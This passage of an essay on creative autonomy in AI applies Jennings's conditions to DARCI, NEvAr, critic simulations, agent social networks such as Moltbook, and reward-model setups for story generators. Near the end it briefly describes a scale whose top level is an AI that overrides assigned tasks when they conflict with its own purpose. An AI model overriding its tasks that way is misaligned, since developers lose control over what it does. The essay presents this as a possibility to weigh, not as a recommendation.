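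One visitor submitted 106 images, experimenting with lighting and image quality, and DARCI accepted 38 of them (36 per cent), compared with 16 per cent for everyone else. He may have made better images, but he may also have worked out what DARCI accepted, which is easier when a juror's standards don't change.

Visitors treated the scores as opinions, and one wrote that DARCI had "some rather odd tastes". Studio 360's radio report *DARCI* (2011) covers a second show in Atlanta, where the program rejected several experienced artists and a six-year-old. Ventura pointed out that human juries often don't reveal their criteria either.

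By Jennings's conditions, DARCI evaluated images by itself and not at random, but it didn't change its own standards. Its networks changed only when people supplied labels, and its makers picked the adjectives for the show. Norton and colleagues also list its lack of social context and past experience as limits. DARCI combined the labels from everyone who trained it into one set of associations, and people who spent more time training it had more influence. The team planned to add a model of each trainer, which would let DARCI estimate each trainer's judgments separately but wouldn't give it standards of its own.

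The same project gave human artists feedback as limited as DARCI's. They received only a number for each drawing and didn't know that it measured how scary the drawing was. After a pirate ship scored well, the other artists drew pirates too, and soon they were all drawing skulls, so they also converged on what the judges rewarded.

### Standards that change

Other programs do change their standards. Norton and colleagues describe NEvAr, an image generator that researchers paired with a neural network trained to tell its images from paintings by famous artists. NEvAr had to produce images that the network would not classify as NEvAr's. The researchers then added the rejected images to the network's training data and started again. Over twelve rounds, NEvAr's style changed dramatically. Its past work helped set the direction, which brings it closer to autonomous change, but the researchers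 set the schedule and the rule for changing.

*Simulating Artist and Critic Dynamics* (Greenfield and Machado, 2009) describes a simulation with four artists and seven critics. The critics compared new images with paintings by artists such as Monet and Picasso. A critic that had accepted nothing for a set number of rounds replaced one of its two model paintings with another at random. Greenfield and Machado report that new styles and trends emerged. But the critics' changes don't meet Jennings's conditions, because their timing followed a fixed rule and the replacement paintings were random.

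*A Data-Driven Architecture for Social Behavior in Creator Networks* (Andrus and Fulda, 2022) cites Jennings and describes a simulation in which creators receive likes from other creators. Likes make a creator more confident, and a confident creator is less likely to change its tastes. When its tastes change, they usually move towards works it has just seen. Andrus and Fulda wanted to reproduce patterns in human communities, such as how often people return feedback, so their simulation doesn't test for autonomy.

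Social networks for AI agents provide far more critics. On Moltbook, agents driven by language models post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared each agent's successive groups of posts, typically ten at a time, to see whether the next group moved towards the agent's best-rated posts and away from its worst-rated ones. The posts shifted this way no more than they would have if the votes had been random.

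In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a partly different conclusion about the same site. They report that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that their posts drifted further from their self-descriptions. However, the posts hardly matched those descriptions to begin with. Only 5.8 per cent passed a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of random pairings would pass. The match also generally weakened during agents' first week, so popularity may not have caused the drift.

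In *AI-Gram*, Shin (2026) found similar stability among 1,007 agents that post images. Their styles did not move towards those of the agents they interacted with, and agents that received more criticism changed slightly less. Shin gives three reasons: every prompt begins with a fixed description of the agent's style, the agent's memory covers only recent events, and a separate model makes the images. These agents had plenty of critics but no lasting place to store a new standard, and Jennings's design needs both.

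### Three ways to train a generator

Jennings's conditions can also be applied to a story generator, depending on where its scores come from:

| Source of the scores | Evaluates without asking | Changes its own standards | Not random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward model | Yes, if the reward model is part of the system | No | Yes |
| A regularly retrained reward model | Yes, between updates | No, the developer directs the changes | Yes |
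| The generator itself | Yes | Possibly, within limits the developer sets | Yes |

A fixed reward model will give the cushion story the same score even after readers have seen a thousand similar stories. That is useful for comparing this month's generator with last month's on one scale, but the scores will become less accurate as readers' tastes change.

Regular retraining solves that problem. If readers get tired of twists, new votes will lower the scores of stories that have them. But the system's standards then change because the readers' standards changed, and the developer decides when to retrain and which votes to use. A large audience also doesn't provide the many critics that Jennings had in mind, because a reward model trained on pooled votes treats ten thousand readers as one critic, much as DARCI did with its trainers.

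A generator that judges its own stories comes closest to forming its own standards. If the same parameters write and judge, training on the stories it rates highest can change how it judges, even though nobody specified the change. But the developer usually writes the judging instructions and chooses which version to keep, and so decides which new standards are acceptable. The generator's initial preferences may also come from the AI judges that labelled its training data. If it slightly prefers stories about a widow in a rocking chair, training on its own verdicts could strengthen that preference even if no reader shares it.

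### Whether autonomy is worth having

The ad generators at Alibaba and Meta raised click rates by learning from people's reactions, so a system can improve without creative autonomy. For some tasks, independent taste would be a defect. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about their taste and then predicts their ratings of images more accurately than human predictors do. Its judgments don't fluctuate over time once it is trained. If it developed its own preferences, its predictions would probably get worse.

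This objection doesn't refute Jennings, because he was asking when a program is more than its programmer's tool, not how to please an audience. Autonomy could be useful to a developer who wants work that the current audience would not think to ask for, but this benefit is still hypothetical. Autonomy could also make a system independent in ways the developer doesn't want. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) reserves its top level of creativity for a system that "modifies its own aesthetic values". Its top level for goals is for a system that overrides assigned tasks when they conflict with its purpose. The scale rates these abilities separately, so a developer could want a system that changes its aesthetic values but doesn't override its tasks.

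A different objection is that people borrow their standards too. Jennings agrees, and his example of a creator begins with a novice who copies a mentor. *Extended Creativity* (2025) treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends partly on how observers interpret a system's actions. By that account, the visitors who found DARCI opinionated gave it a little autonomy, although their impressions did not change how it scored images.

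*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that language models, unlike people, have no inner lives and therefore no artistic intention. It adds that giving an agent an internal monologue doesn't change this, because a model generates the monologue too. Even if this is right, a model might still have creative autonomy under Jennings's conditions, which concern how standards change and don't mention inner life.

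A developer could test for such changes. Suppose the admired editor starts to dislike stories about neighbours. A generator that only copies the editor would lower its score for the cushion story. One with standards of its own would keep the score fairly high and apply its reasons for that score to stories the editor had never seen.
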